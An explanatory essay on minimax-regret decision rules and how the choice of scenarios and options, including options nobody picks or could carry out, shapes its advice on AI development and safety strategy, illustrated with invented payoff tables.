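# How the choice of scenarios and options shapes minimax-regret advice on AI strategy

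## What is minimax regret, and how does it enter arguments about AI strategy?

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on the possible futures. An option's regret in a given future is the difference between the value it delivers and the value the best available option would have delivered in that future. Someone following the rule finds each option's largest regret across the possible futures, then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Statisticians, energy planners and climate economists have used the rule for decades. People who argue about how fast to build artificial intelligence, and how much to spend on making it safe, now use its terms and occasionally its reasoning.

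The rule needs two lists. One is the scenario set, the futures that the analysis treats as possible. The other is the menu, the full list of options, meaning strategies that someone could choose. For every pairing of an option with a scenario the analyst writes down a payoff, a number for how good the result would be. The best payoff that any option on the menu achieves in a scenario is that scenario's benchmark, and an option's regret there is the benchmark minus the option's own payoff. With u(x, s) for the payoff of option x in scenario s, and B(s) for the benchmark (the largest u(y, s) among all options y on the menu), the rule reads:

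**Choose the option x that minimises the maximum, over all scenarios s, of [B(s) − u(x, s)].**

The expression contains no probabilities. But because regret is a difference between payoffs, the payoffs must do more than rank the outcomes. A drop from 80 to 50 must mean the same loss in every scenario.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review of a book by Abraham Wald. Wald had studied maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recount that Savage objected to the pessimism of looking only at worst cases. They also place both rules within a longer procedure, in which a decision maker first discards dominated options. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Almost everyone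 accepts this step, but it usually leaves several options, and in their account no method of choosing among them is uniquely correct.

### A worked example

Suppose a government has three options. Full speed means building AI as fast as money and chips allow, with little safety work. Moderate preparation diverts some effort into safety research, testing and oversight. Heavy preparation diverts much more and slows development. The government considers four scenarios for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did: it does not arrive this century; it arrives and is safe without special effort; it arrives and is safe only if people have prepared; or it arrives and ends in disaster whatever anyone does. The payoffs below, on a scale from 0 (disaster) to 100, are invented for illustration.

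| Payoff | No transformative AI | Safe without special effort | Safe only with preparation | Doom whatever we do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate preparation | 45 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Heavy preparation | 15 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| *Benchmark* | *50* | *100* | *80* | *0* |

No option here dominates another. Full speed does best if AI never becomes transformative or is safe anyway, because preparation then costs something and buys nothing. Heavy preparation does best if safety depends on it. Subtracting each payoff from the benchmark at the foot of its column gives the regrets:

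| Regret | No transformative AI | Safe without special effort | Safe only with preparation | Doom whatever we do | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Moderate preparation | 5 | 10 | 30 | 0 | **30** |
| Heavy preparation | 35 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Minimax regret selects moderate preparation, whose maximum regret is 30, compared with 35 for heavy preparation and 80 for the third option. Moderate preparation is not the sole best option in any scenario, which is fairly typical because the rule favours options that are never very far behind the best. Its advantage over heavy preparation is only 5 points and comes from comparing two different futures. Moderate preparation has its largest regret where safety needed more work than it provided, while heavy preparation has its largest regret where AI never became transformative.

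With the same payoffs, maximin gives a three-way tie, since every option has a worst payoff of 0 in the doom scenario. Under equal-weight averaging, which treats the four scenarios as equally likely, moderate preparation again comes out best, with an average payoff of 46.25, compared with 43.75 for heavy preparation and 37.5 for full speed.

Expected value depends on the decision maker's own probabilities. If p1, p2 and p3 are the probabilities of the first three scenarios, heavy preparation beats the other two options when p3 is greater than p1 + p2/3, and full speed beats them when p3 is less than (p1 + 2 × p2)/10. Someone who gives "safe only with preparation" a 50 percent chance, "no transformative AI" and "safe without special effort" 20 percent each, and doom 10 percent should prepare heavily. Someone who gives the first two scenarios 40 percent each and the last two 10 percent each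 should go at full speed, which has an expected value of 60, against 59 for moderate preparation. Two people can therefore agree on every number in the table and still choose different options. Minimax regret gives them an answer without requiring them to settle whose probabilities are right.

Taking the maximum distinguishes the rule more than using regrets does. For any given set of probabilities, averaging regrets ranks the options the same way as averaging payoffs, because the average benchmark is the same for every option. In the example, the average regrets are 20, 11.25 and 13.75, each equal to the average benchmark of 57.5 minus the option's average payoff.

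### Why planners like it

Minimax regret is popular in infrastructure planning, where it is sometimes called "least worst regret". Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the future of home heating in Britain as a typical case. Much of it may move to hydrogen or electric heat pumps, and they see no reasonable way to assign probabilities to the possible mixes in 2040. Minimax regret doesn't require those probabilities. It also gives planners a clear-cut procedure, which matters when a public decision will make money for some firms but not others, and the losers may suspect favouritism.

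Regret also has the advantage of counting only differences the decision can make. If a scenario brings costs that the planner's choice does not affect, those costs cancel in the subtraction. Under a worst-cost rule they do not cancel, so a scenario that is terrible under every option can determine the choice even if the options differ only trivially in it.

To see whether this helps on average, Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three possible decisions and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an expected cost of about 0.343, and minimising the worst regret gave about 0.329. Choosing the decision with the lowest average cost, which must do best when the scenarios are equally likely, gave 0.325. So in this artificial setting minimax regret loses very little by ignoring the probabilities, but real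 problems may have more than two scenarios, and those scenarios may not be equally likely.

The same authors warn that a planner who drops probabilities may only swap one arbitrary input for another, the choice of a handful of scenarios, and that adding an option nobody picks can change which option minimax regret recommends. Dominitz and Manski make the point about scenarios in general terms, noting that with the options, payoffs and rule held fixed, the chosen action "can vary markedly" with the list of possible states.

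### Why AI strategy invites the rule

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties cannot agree on probabilities or on a model of how actions lead to outcomes. AI strategy meets both conditions.

The first disagreement is over timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research institute RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reviews forecasts of AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better. Prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though the two milestones sound nearly alike. At the short end, *Foundational beliefs*, an essay on AI safety strategy, adopts the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of a 50 percent chance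 of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2029. Differing definitions explain part of the spread, but Sarma and colleagues find that much of it remains, and that experts who trained alike, work side by side and study the same evidence often still disagree sharply about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

Estimates of the danger differ even more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds on a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the chance of an irreversible loss of human control is 75 percent if companies run at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Sceptical forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century well below 1 percent. These figures measure different things, since the 75 percent assumes that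 the rapid climb happens, but they still differ by a factor of around 100.

The disagreement is about the model as well as the probabilities. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and a regulator has to write the rules before finding out. In the example, the 50 and the 80 in the column "safe only with preparation" are also in dispute. A decision rule that needs no probabilities still needs payoffs, so it deals with only part of this difficulty.

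### Formal and informal regret arguments about AI

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate economics paper, shows what a full analysis involves. It evaluates 100 candidate policies in each of 100 states of the world, which gives 10,000 performance values. A policy's regret in a state is how far it falls short of the optimal policy for that state, and the paper recommends the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Climate economists often use regret because they think maximin is too cautious. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, describes the regret method as the less conservative of the two.

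No published study appears to have done the same for AI strategies, with a table of options and scenarios and a regret in every cell. In AI research, "minimax regret" also refers to a method for training AI agents to behave well across varied environments, as in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). The debate over AI strategy instead relies on looser arguments that use the word "regret" or reason in a similar spirit.

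Arguments about AI strategy most commonly invoke regret by recommending "no-regret moves". In *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025), from the newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists steps such as building up independent testing of AI systems, better government monitoring of the economy, and tighter security at leading developers. Clark calls these actions "no regret" because they help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040. That is a sensible reason to favor them, but it is a claim about payoffs, not regret. An option has no regret in the formal sense only if it does as well as the best available option in every scenario, and if such an option existed, nobody would need a decision rule. Being useful in every scenario is a much weaker condition. For example, heavy preparation has a payoff of 15 in the scenario without transformative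 AI, but a regret of 35. Finding the regret of Clark's steps would require specifying what else the same money and political attention could have achieved.

Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, are more explicit about what they mean in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They hold each proposal to five criteria, one of which is that it should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI that automates AI research and the risks that come with it prove unlikely. This criterion limits regret in scenarios where the worry was misplaced, but not in those where the worry was justified and the proposal was too small. A government that applied only this test to the example would accept full speed, which loses nothing in the scenario without transformative AI but has the largest regret of any option. Fist and colleagues also choose measures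 meant to help in the dangerous scenarios, but they do not measure how far those measures would fall short of the best available response.

"Better safe than sorry" errs in the other direction. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 policy proposal, argues that if transformative AI may arrive in the near or medium term, then virtually anything a government can do to improve the odds of a good transition, even marginally, is worthwhile. This argument focuses on the scenarios where preparation helps and gives almost no weight to the others. Formal minimax regret measures over-preparation and under-preparation on the same scale, which is why heavy preparation loses in the table. The general form of the argument is the precautionary principle. Its rival is the innovation principle, and Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that interest groups in AI policy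 invoke one or the other depending on which side they are on. RAND's discussion of whether under-preparing is worse than over-preparing is a similar kind of argument, since it compares the two errors in words rather than numbers.

Some formal work provides worst-case guarantees without calculating regret. Gan looks for policies that cap both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the length of delay at every level of safety-research productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. One such policy puts all computing power into safety first and then replays the normal development path. At the lowest productivity for which it stays within both limits, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, against 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. A regret analysis would also find the best policy for each level of productivity and measure how far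 this one falls short of it.

The closest published work to a minimax-regret comparison of options across AI futures is *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG). Its five scenarios range from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems improve themselves. Seven staff members scored more than forty policy options from 1 to 3 on urgency, political tractability and difficulty, and judged how each would hold up in each scenario. CFG kept twenty. For instance, it rates a unified European capital market as critical if a few firms dominate AI and as less urgent if progress plateaus. The report gives no numerical payoffs across scenarios, so it has no benchmarks for calculating regret. The evaluators judged whether each option was valuable in a scenario, not how much better another option would have done there. CFG also presents the twenty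 as a package to adopt together, so they are not really competing.

The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* makes an explicit minimax-regret argument. It considers a country in a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, that can either keep to an agreed pause or secretly defect. The probabilities that a rival is cheating and that cheating would succeed are unknown within wide ranges. Pausing leads to the most regret if the rival defects and wins, which the post values as an astronomically large but finite loss. Defecting leads to the most regret if the country is caught and suffers sanctions or military strikes, a much smaller finite penalty. Defecting therefore minimises maximum regret.

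The argument is valid for the scenarios it lists, but the post overstates the result when it calls pausing a "dominated" strategy. If defecting dominated pausing, defecting would have no regret in any scenario, yet the post assigns it some. The list of scenarios is a bigger problem. A commenter objected that the AIs themselves might win, in which case the defector would lose along with everyone else. The post's author replied that the prize then becomes a lottery, and that a pause would be no easier to verify. But if defecting leads to human extinction and pausing would have prevented it, the regret of defecting is the value of everything lost, rather than a bounded penalty for getting caught.

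## How can an option that nobody chooses change the verdict?

An option's regret depends on the other options as well as on its own payoffs, because regret is measured against the best payoff available in each scenario. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth strategy to the government's list, a crash programme that builds AI at wartime pace and drops all safety work. Its payoff is 50 if transformative AI does not arrive, 175 if AI is safe without special effort, −20 if safety depended on preparation, and 0 in the doom scenario. The 175 and −20 fall outside the original range because getting safe AI years sooner is worth more than any outcome in the first table, and an all-out rush into an avoidable disaster ends slightly worse than full speed does. The other three options keep their payoffs.

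| Regret | No transformative AI | Safe without special effort | Safe only with preparation | Doom whatever we do | Largest regret | Largest regret before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 75 | 80 | 0 | **80** | 80 |
| Moderate preparation | 5 | 85 | 30 | 0 | 85 | **30** |
| Heavy preparation | 35 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 35 |
| Crash programme | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |

The crash programme ranks last, so nobody who follows the rule would choose it. But including it as an option changes the verdict from moderate preparation to full speed.

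The new option raises the benchmark in the second scenario from 100 to 175, which adds 75 to the regret of each old option there. Full speed's largest regret is still the 80 it has in the third scenario, because its regret in the second is now 75. Moderate preparation's regret in the second scenario rises from 10 to 85. The same addition affects the two options differently because the rule uses only each option's largest regret. If the rule averaged regrets instead, every old option's average would rise by 18.75 and their order would stay the same. Equal-weight averaging would pick the crash programme, whose average payoff is 51.25, but adding an option could never make it switch from moderate preparation to full speed. Maximin would put the crash programme last and leave the other three tied.

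Adding the crash programme changes the minimax-regret choice to full speed only if the programme's payoff in the second scenario is between 170 and 200. Below 170, the choice would still be moderate preparation, and above 200, it would be the crash programme itself.

Moderate preparation originally won partly because the options included full speed, which the rule rejects because it has the highest maximum regret of the first three. Without full speed, the benchmark in the first scenario drops from 50 to 45, heavy preparation's largest regret falls to 30, and heavy preparation ties with moderate preparation.

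### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Minimax regret breaks a requirement called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding or removing an option that nobody chooses should not change the choice. To state it exactly, let C(M) be the set of options that a rule picks from a menu M, and let N be a list of further options. The rule satisfies the requirement if, for every M and N:

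**C(M ∪ N) ∩ M is either C(M) or empty.**

When options are added to the menu, the rule must either keep its old winners, perhaps alongside new ones, or pick only new options. In the example, M is the original three strategies, N is the crash programme, C(M) is moderate preparation and C(M ∪ N) is full speed. The requirement forbids this switch because full speed was already in M and did not win there.

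The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the objection in 1954, and Manski (2019) quotes the passage in *Econometrics For Decision Making*. It describes the same pattern, in which the rule picks strategy d3 from a list of four but picks d2 if d4 becomes unavailable. Chernoff called the objection "very serious" and thought that an undesirable strategy should have no influence on the choice among the rest. Manski points out that Chernoff doesn't explain why a reasonable rule must behave this way. Some later theorists, such as Ken Binmore, have sided with Chernoff. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance* explains that Chernoff's own postulate was slightly weaker than the condition above, because it would let one of two tied winners drop out when a new option joins the winners.

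A decision maker who breaks the requirement has no single ranking of the options. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player called Ida minimises regret and is indifferent between three of her four actions. If one of the three becomes unavailable, she is no longer indifferent between the other two and picks one of them. No single ranking produces both choices, so a theory of regret has to describe what people choose from each menu separately.

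### How widespread the effect is

The crash programme may look like a freak case, with payoffs chosen to cause trouble. Anderson and Zachary show that the opportunity nearly always exists. Their Lemma 1 says that if some option is strictly best in at least one scenario, then adding one suitable new option makes it the minimax-regret choice. The recipe has two steps:

1. Let the new option beat the favoured one in the scenario where the favoured one was best, by a margin at least as large as the favoured option's biggest regret elsewhere. That margin becomes the favoured option's largest regret. Every other old option does worse in that scenario, so each now has a larger regret.
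2. Make the new option bad enough somewhere else that its own largest regret exceeds the margin, and nowhere else better than the existing benchmark.

For instance, heavy preparation wins if we add an all-out safety programme that has a payoff of 115 if safety depends on preparation and 0 in every other scenario. The largest regrets become 35 for heavy preparation, 65 for moderate preparation, 100 for the new option and 115 for full speed. A payoff of 86 would be enough. The formula in Anderson and Zachary's preprint fails for some tables, including this one, but the recipe above works for every table. Adding a single option to the original menu can therefore make either full speed or heavy preparation win, depending on the option. The lemma also holds if regret is the shortfall from the average option instead of the best, but it fails if regret is the shortfall from the median option, because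 a single extreme entry barely moves the median.

Adding up squared regrets, instead of taking the largest, would still let a third option change the preference between two others. Lemma 2 covers any rule that compares at least three options and scores each one by a continuous function of its regrets that never improves when a regret grows. If changing the costs of a third option never alters such a rule's preference between the other two, the rule is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

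The proof starts from the effect the crash programme had. Changing a third option's cost in one scenario can move the benchmark there, which adds the same amount to the regrets of the first two options. By assumption, this doesn't change the preference between those two. Repeating the argument for each scenario shows that any list of amounts, one per scenario, can be added to both options' regrets without changing the preference.

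If the rule treats two lists of regrets, R and R + a, as equally good, it must treat R + a/2 as equally good too. If it preferred R to R + a/2, then adding a/2 to both sides shows that it would also prefer R + a/2 to R + a, and therefore R to R + a. The same reasoning works for any rational fraction of a, and continuity extends it to the others. Lists that the rule treats as equally good therefore lie on flat surfaces, and these surfaces are parallel because adding the same amounts to every list preserves preferences. The rule therefore ranks options by a weighted sum of their regrets. The weights cannot be negative, so they can be rescaled to add up to 1 and used as probabilities, and ranking by expected regret is the same as ranking by expected cost.

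The conclusion does not apply to minimax regret because the rule's surfaces have corners where an option's largest regret switches from one scenario to another. The lemma covers only rules built on regrets. Maximin satisfies independence without probabilities because it uses no benchmark.

### Cycles and projects

Dependence on the menu can also make pairwise comparisons go round in a circle. Anderson and Zachary give a case with three options, x, y and z. If z is unavailable the rule prefers y to x, if x is unavailable it prefers z to y, and if y is unavailable it prefers x to z. These illustrative payoffs produce such a cycle:

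| Payoff | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| z | 0 | 2 | 1 |

When only x and y are compared, x has a largest regret of 2 (in scenario C) and y has 1, so y wins. In the same way, z beats y and x beats z. When all three are compared, each has a largest regret of 2, so they tie. If an agency compared two options and then compared the winner with the third, it would always choose the third, so whoever set the order would in effect choose the policy.

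Their example about building projects is closer to what planners do. National Grid, which runs Britain's electricity transmission network, carries out a least-worst-regret analysis each year as part of deciding which network reinforcements to start. In the example there are three projects and three scenarios, and a planner can build any combination. The costs simply add up, with negative numbers for projects that save money:

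| Cost | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scenario B | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| Scenario C | 1 | −2 | −2 |

With all three projects available, the minimax-regret choice is to build only Y, which has a largest regret of 2. If Z is unavailable, the choice is to build X and Y, with a largest regret of 1. So the planner never builds Z, but whether Z is available determines whether the planner builds X.

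Adding Z changes the verdict by lowering the cost of the cheapest plan in scenario C. Without Z, the cheapest plan there is Y alone, at −2, and building X as well costs 1 more. With Z, the cheapest plan is Y and Z together, at −4. This adds 2 to the regret of each existing plan in scenario C, so the regret of building X and Y rises from 1 to 3. The regret of Y alone rises from 0 to 2, but its maximum regret does not change because it already had a regret of 2 in scenario A. X and Z are connected only through the regret calculation. A firm that wanted to build X could therefore lose the contract because another firm offered a project that nobody wanted, and somebody might use this effect on purpose.

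### Additions that cannot change the ranking

A new option can change the ranking of the old ones only if it beats the existing benchmark in at least one scenario. Otherwise the old options keep the same regrets and therefore the same order, even if the new option wins. For example, a compromise scoring 45, 85, 60 and 0 in the four AI scenarios would have a largest regret of 20 and would beat all three original strategies, but moderate preparation would still rank ahead of heavy preparation, and heavy preparation ahead of full speed.

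Only the options that set benchmarks can affect the order of the others, which makes a minimax-regret study easier to check. In the original table, those options are full speed and heavy preparation. A reader worried about missing options needs only to ask whether any of them would score above 50, 100 or 80 in the first three scenarios, respectively, and can ignore those that wouldn't.

An option that is worse than another in every scenario has no effect on minimax-regret advice, but it can affect what people choose. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers offered 106 people a choice between $6 and a good pen, and 36 percent took the pen. Another 115 people were also offered an inferior pen. Only 2 percent took it, but the share choosing the good pen rose to 46 percent. Psychologists call this the decoy effect, and minimax regret cannot reproduce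 it.

Gulko and Leung propose a rule, maximin safety, under which an option that nobody chooses can change the verdict. The rule measures how far each option is above the worst option on the menu in each scenario, and picks the option whose smallest margin is largest. In their example, a travel camera gives payoffs of 4 on safari and 4 at the World Cup, while a sports camera gives 2 and 6. Each is the worst camera in one of the two situations, so each has a smallest margin of 0 and they tie. A shop then adds an obsolete camera with payoffs of 3 and 3, which is worse than the travel camera in both situations. The travel camera now has margins of 2 and 1, while the sports camera still has a margin of 0 on safari, so the travel camera wins. Adding a dominated option can also reverse a strict preference under this rule.

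Adding a crash programme that does extremely well in one scenario can therefore change how minimax regret ranks the other options, and adding a strategy that does far worse than the rest in one scenario can change how maximin safety ranks them. Maximin safety gives no guidance for the AI table, because every option's margin in the doom scenario is 0.

### The axioms behind the rule

Instead of judging a rule by examples, one can find a list of basic requirements, or axioms, that only that rule satisfies. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) did this for several ways of choosing without probabilities. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) adapts Milnor's work and obtains three rules from nearly the same list of axioms.

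All three rules rank the options on any given menu completely and without cycles. The cycle above is consistent with this because each of its comparisons uses a different menu. The rules ignore scenario labels, so no scenario counts as more likely than another, and they prefer an option that is better in every scenario. If two options rank equally, a coin toss between them ranks at least as high. Preferences do not jump when payoffs change very slightly, and listing the same scenario twice makes no difference. The rules differ in how they treat new options and outside risk, meaning a chance that an outcome unrelated to the decision replaces its result.

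| Rule | A new option never reorders the old ones if it is | Outside risk never changes the ranking if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | any option at all | the same in every scenario |
| Minimax regret | nowhere the sole best option | any risk that all the options share |
| Maximin safety | nowhere the sole worst option | any risk that all the options share |

Maximin satisfies full independence of irrelevant alternatives, but losses unrelated to the decision can affect its choice. Minimax regret cancels those losses but satisfies only the weaker form of independence. A rule based on regrets can satisfy the full form only if it uses probabilities (Lemma 2).

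The theorem requires the scenarios to share some range of possible payoffs, so that a good result in the worst scenario beats a bad result in the best one. A scenario in which only disaster is possible fails this condition, and the axioms then no longer single out one rule. Strictly speaking, they do not justify minimax regret for the AI table while it includes the doom column.

Later work connects the influence of unchosen options to missing probabilities. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, gives axioms for a decision maker who anticipates regret but may also think some scenarios more likely than others. This decision maker considers a set of probability distributions over the scenarios and minimises the worst expected regret across the set. This is Savage's rule when the set contains every distribution, but it reduces to expected utility when the set contains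 only one, and unchosen options then no longer affect the choice.

*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) uses failures of independence to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that a person cannot express as a single set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary describe two of Stoye's eight axioms as limited forms of independence. One applies to menus where no option's result depends on the scenario. The other applies when new options are no better, in any scenario, than the best existing option in that scenario. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on this second condition to extend minimax regret to decisions that use data.

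On this reading, we should expect the crash programme to influence the verdict when a government will not commit to probabilities. But maximin also does without probabilities, and it satisfies independence. Doing without probabilities therefore allows this influence but doesn't require it, so anyone who wants to use minimax regret still needs a reason to accept the influence.

### Is it reasonable to compare a choice with what was available?

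Manski (2008) offers such a reason in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*. He holds that advice should help people do well in the choice they actually face, a principle called "respect for actuality". A farmer choosing between corn, soy and leaving a field fallow wants a good profit from that decision, and how the farmer would choose from some other list of crops doesn't matter. Manski thinks everyone should accept only one demand, which is never to choose a dominated option. Minimax regret meets this demand whenever there is a single winner. If another option dominated the winner, that option's regret would be no larger than the winner's in any scenario. Its largest regret would then be no larger either, so the winner would not have won alone.

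The guarantee against choosing a dominated option is weak. No option in the AI table dominates another, with or without the crash programme, so the guarantee doesn't help judge whether switching from moderate preparation to full speed was sensible. Anderson and Zachary also give an example in which minimax regret picks an option that looks poor. Option x costs 4, 3 and 3 in three scenarios, y costs 0, 5 and 2, and z costs 5, 0 and 0. The rule picks x, even though x would not have the lowest average cost under any probabilities. Tossing a coin between y and z has expected costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which is better than x in every scenario. Manski's claim therefore holds only if the menu includes the coin toss, in which case the rule no longer picks x. Moderate preparation does not have this problem, since it is the best option on average under some probabilities.

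The argument from actuality also doesn't explain the switch. Moving from moderate preparation to full speed gains 5 points if transformative AI never arrives and 10 if it is safe anyway, and loses 50 if safety needed preparation. Adding the crash programme to the list of options doesn't change these figures, but a government that follows the rule rejects the move before the addition and accepts it afterwards.

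A defender can reply that regret measures something real. Manski describes maximum regret as showing how much not knowing the true scenario harms a decision. A government that knew AI would be safe could launch the crash programme, so moderate preparation now has a regret of 85 points in that scenario instead of 10. That is a good reason to spend more on finding out whether AI will be safe. It is less clearly a reason to change strategy, because regret in that scenario rose by the same 75 points for each of the old options. Someone who cares most about the largest shortfall may still say that the safe scenario now has more at stake, so small differences there deserve more attention. That view is coherent, but it makes the stakes depend on an option the government has rejected.

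The economist Amartya Sen also defends dependence on the menu, by arguing that context can matter. A polite guest might leave the last apple in a bowl but take one if there were two. The second apple changes what taking an apple means, however, so a careful table would give the act a different payoff in each case. The crash programme could matter in this way if the government learned from discovering it that early, safe AI is worth more than anyone had thought. The analyst should then redo the table with a higher payoff for full speed as well. In the example the old payoffs stay fixed, so the government learns nothing of this kind.

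Cycles in preferences raise a similar issue. Savage later wrote that noticing a cycle in his own preferences made him uncomfortable, and that on reflection he found at least one of them mistaken. Manski replies with the farmer, who now has three fields. Corn earns 2 in one state of the world and loses 1 in the other, soy does the reverse, and fallow land earns nothing. The first field can take corn or soy, the second can take soy or lie fallow, and the third can take corn or lie fallow. Planting corn in the first field and soy in the second while leaving the third fallow looks like a cycle, but it earns 1 in either state, and no other plan dominates it. This works because the farmer makes all three choices at once and adds up the profits, so a gain on one field offsets a loss on another. A government that must pick a single national AI strategy can't offset losses this way.

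Appealing to the choice people actually face also assumes that they know what their options are. The farmer has only a few, and can check them at the seed merchant's. An analyst of AI strategy has to draw up the list and decide whether a "crash programme" is a separate option, an extreme version of full speed, or something no government could carry out. Whichever it is, listing it raises the benchmark against which regret is measured.

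## Should options that cannot be carried out count as benchmarks?

A government could launch a crash programme, but other strategies may be beyond any government's power. An analyst can still enter them in a payoff table. One example is a verified global pause, in which every country stops developing more advanced AI and can check that the others have stopped. Suppose its payoff is 5 if transformative AI does not arrive this century, because the world pays for inspections and gives up useful products for nothing. If AI would have been safe anyway, the payoff is 40, because the benefits come decades late. If safety depends on preparation, it is 100, because researchers get all the time they need. In the doom scenario it is 0, because a pause that could avert doom would be a different option.

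| Regret | No transformative AI | Safe without special effort | Safe only with preparation | Doom whatever we do | Largest regret | Largest regret before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Moderate preparation | 5 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 | **30** |
| Heavy preparation | 35 | 20 | 20 | 0 | **35** | 35 |
| Verified global pause | 45 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | – |

Adding the pause changes the minimax-regret choice from moderate to heavy preparation, although the pause itself ranks third. The pause raises the benchmark from 80 to 100 in the third scenario, where moderate preparation already had its largest regret. Heavy preparation's largest regret is in the scenario without transformative AI, where the pause doesn't change the benchmark. Any payoff between 85 and 140 for the pause in the third scenario would cause the same switch.

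Anderson and Zachary's lemma implies that adding a suitable option can change the minimax-regret advice in almost any table. Here, the added option is a pause, which governments may be unable to bring about. If no government can, the advice to prepare heavily depends on an option that nobody has.

### What regret can be measured against

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, write the rule with two menus. M is the menu that sets the benchmarks, and M′ is the menu the decision maker can choose from. With B_M(s) for the best payoff that any option in M achieves in scenario s, the rule becomes:

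**Choose the option x in M′ that minimises the maximum, over all scenarios s, of [B_M(s) − u(x, s)].**

In the usual version, M and M′ are the same. If the analyst includes the pause in M but not in M′, heavy preparation still has the smallest maximum regret, at 35 compared with 50 and 100. The pause can therefore influence the choice even when people cannot choose it, so the analyst also has to decide whether it belongs in M.

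The narrowest benchmark is the best option that the decision maker could carry out. A wider one is the best that someone with perfect foresight could do. The two are the same if foresight only helps in choosing among existing options, but they differ if it would also help in designing new ones. For example, a government that knew exactly which safety problem it would face might design a programme with a payoff of 95 in the third scenario, where heavy preparation gets 80. Without foresight, it wouldn't know what to design. A third benchmark is a fixed reference, such as current policy. The table gives each strategy's largest shortfall from these benchmarks, using the invented 95 for perfect foresight.

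| Largest shortfall from: | Best feasible option | Perfect foresight | Current policy, if it is full speed | Current policy, if it is moderate preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80 | 95 | **0** | 50 |
| Moderate preparation | **30** | 45 | 10 | **0** |
| Heavy preparation | 35 | **35** | 35 | 30 |

Using current policy as a fixed reference removes the problem with unchosen options, because adding an option to the menu doesn't change the reference. But it creates a strong bias toward current policy, because any alternative that does worse in even one scenario is penalized for that shortfall, and current policy can't have one. Under this rule, the government should therefore keep its current policy unless some alternative is at least as good in every scenario.

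McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics*, compare many ways of scoring options under deep uncertainty, including regret measured against the best option and against a baseline. They tested their framework on water supply in Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como and flood protection on a hypothetical river. Two measures usually rank options alike if they work in similar ways and the options keep roughly the same order across scenarios. The order of the AI strategies changes between scenarios, so the choice of benchmark is likely to matter for them.

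### Which benchmarks analysts use

Robust decision making is a planning method that uses computer models to test strategies against a wide range of futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set it out in a 2003 RAND report, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Their benchmark in each future is the best of the candidate strategies, which they explain as the one past decision makers would have chosen with perfect foresight. Such foresight would not let decision makers carry out a strategy that was otherwise beyond their power. But the candidates are whatever strategies the analysts put into the model, so if they include a pause, it can set the benchmark even if no one could carry it out.

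The report calls a strategy robust if its regret is small over a wide range of futures, which is a looser test than minimising the largest regret. Suppose "small" means 30 or less. Without the pause as a benchmark, moderate preparation passes in all four AI scenarios, while full speed and heavy preparation each pass in three. With the pause included, each of the three strategies passes in three scenarios, so moderate preparation no longer does better than the other two.

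RAND also offers relative regret, which divides the regret by the best payoff in that future. On this measure, counting the pause as a benchmark doesn't change the result. Moderate preparation's regret is at most 50 percent of the best payoff, while heavy preparation's is 70 percent if transformative AI never arrives. The doom scenario has to be left out because its best payoff is zero, and the percentages depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale.

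Econometricians face a similar choice when they study how to decide from data who should receive a treatment, such as job training. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, describes the mainstream approach, in which the benchmark is an oracle who knows the true average welfare that each policy under consideration would produce and picks the best. Regret is the average welfare lost by following the policy chosen from the data instead of the oracle's.

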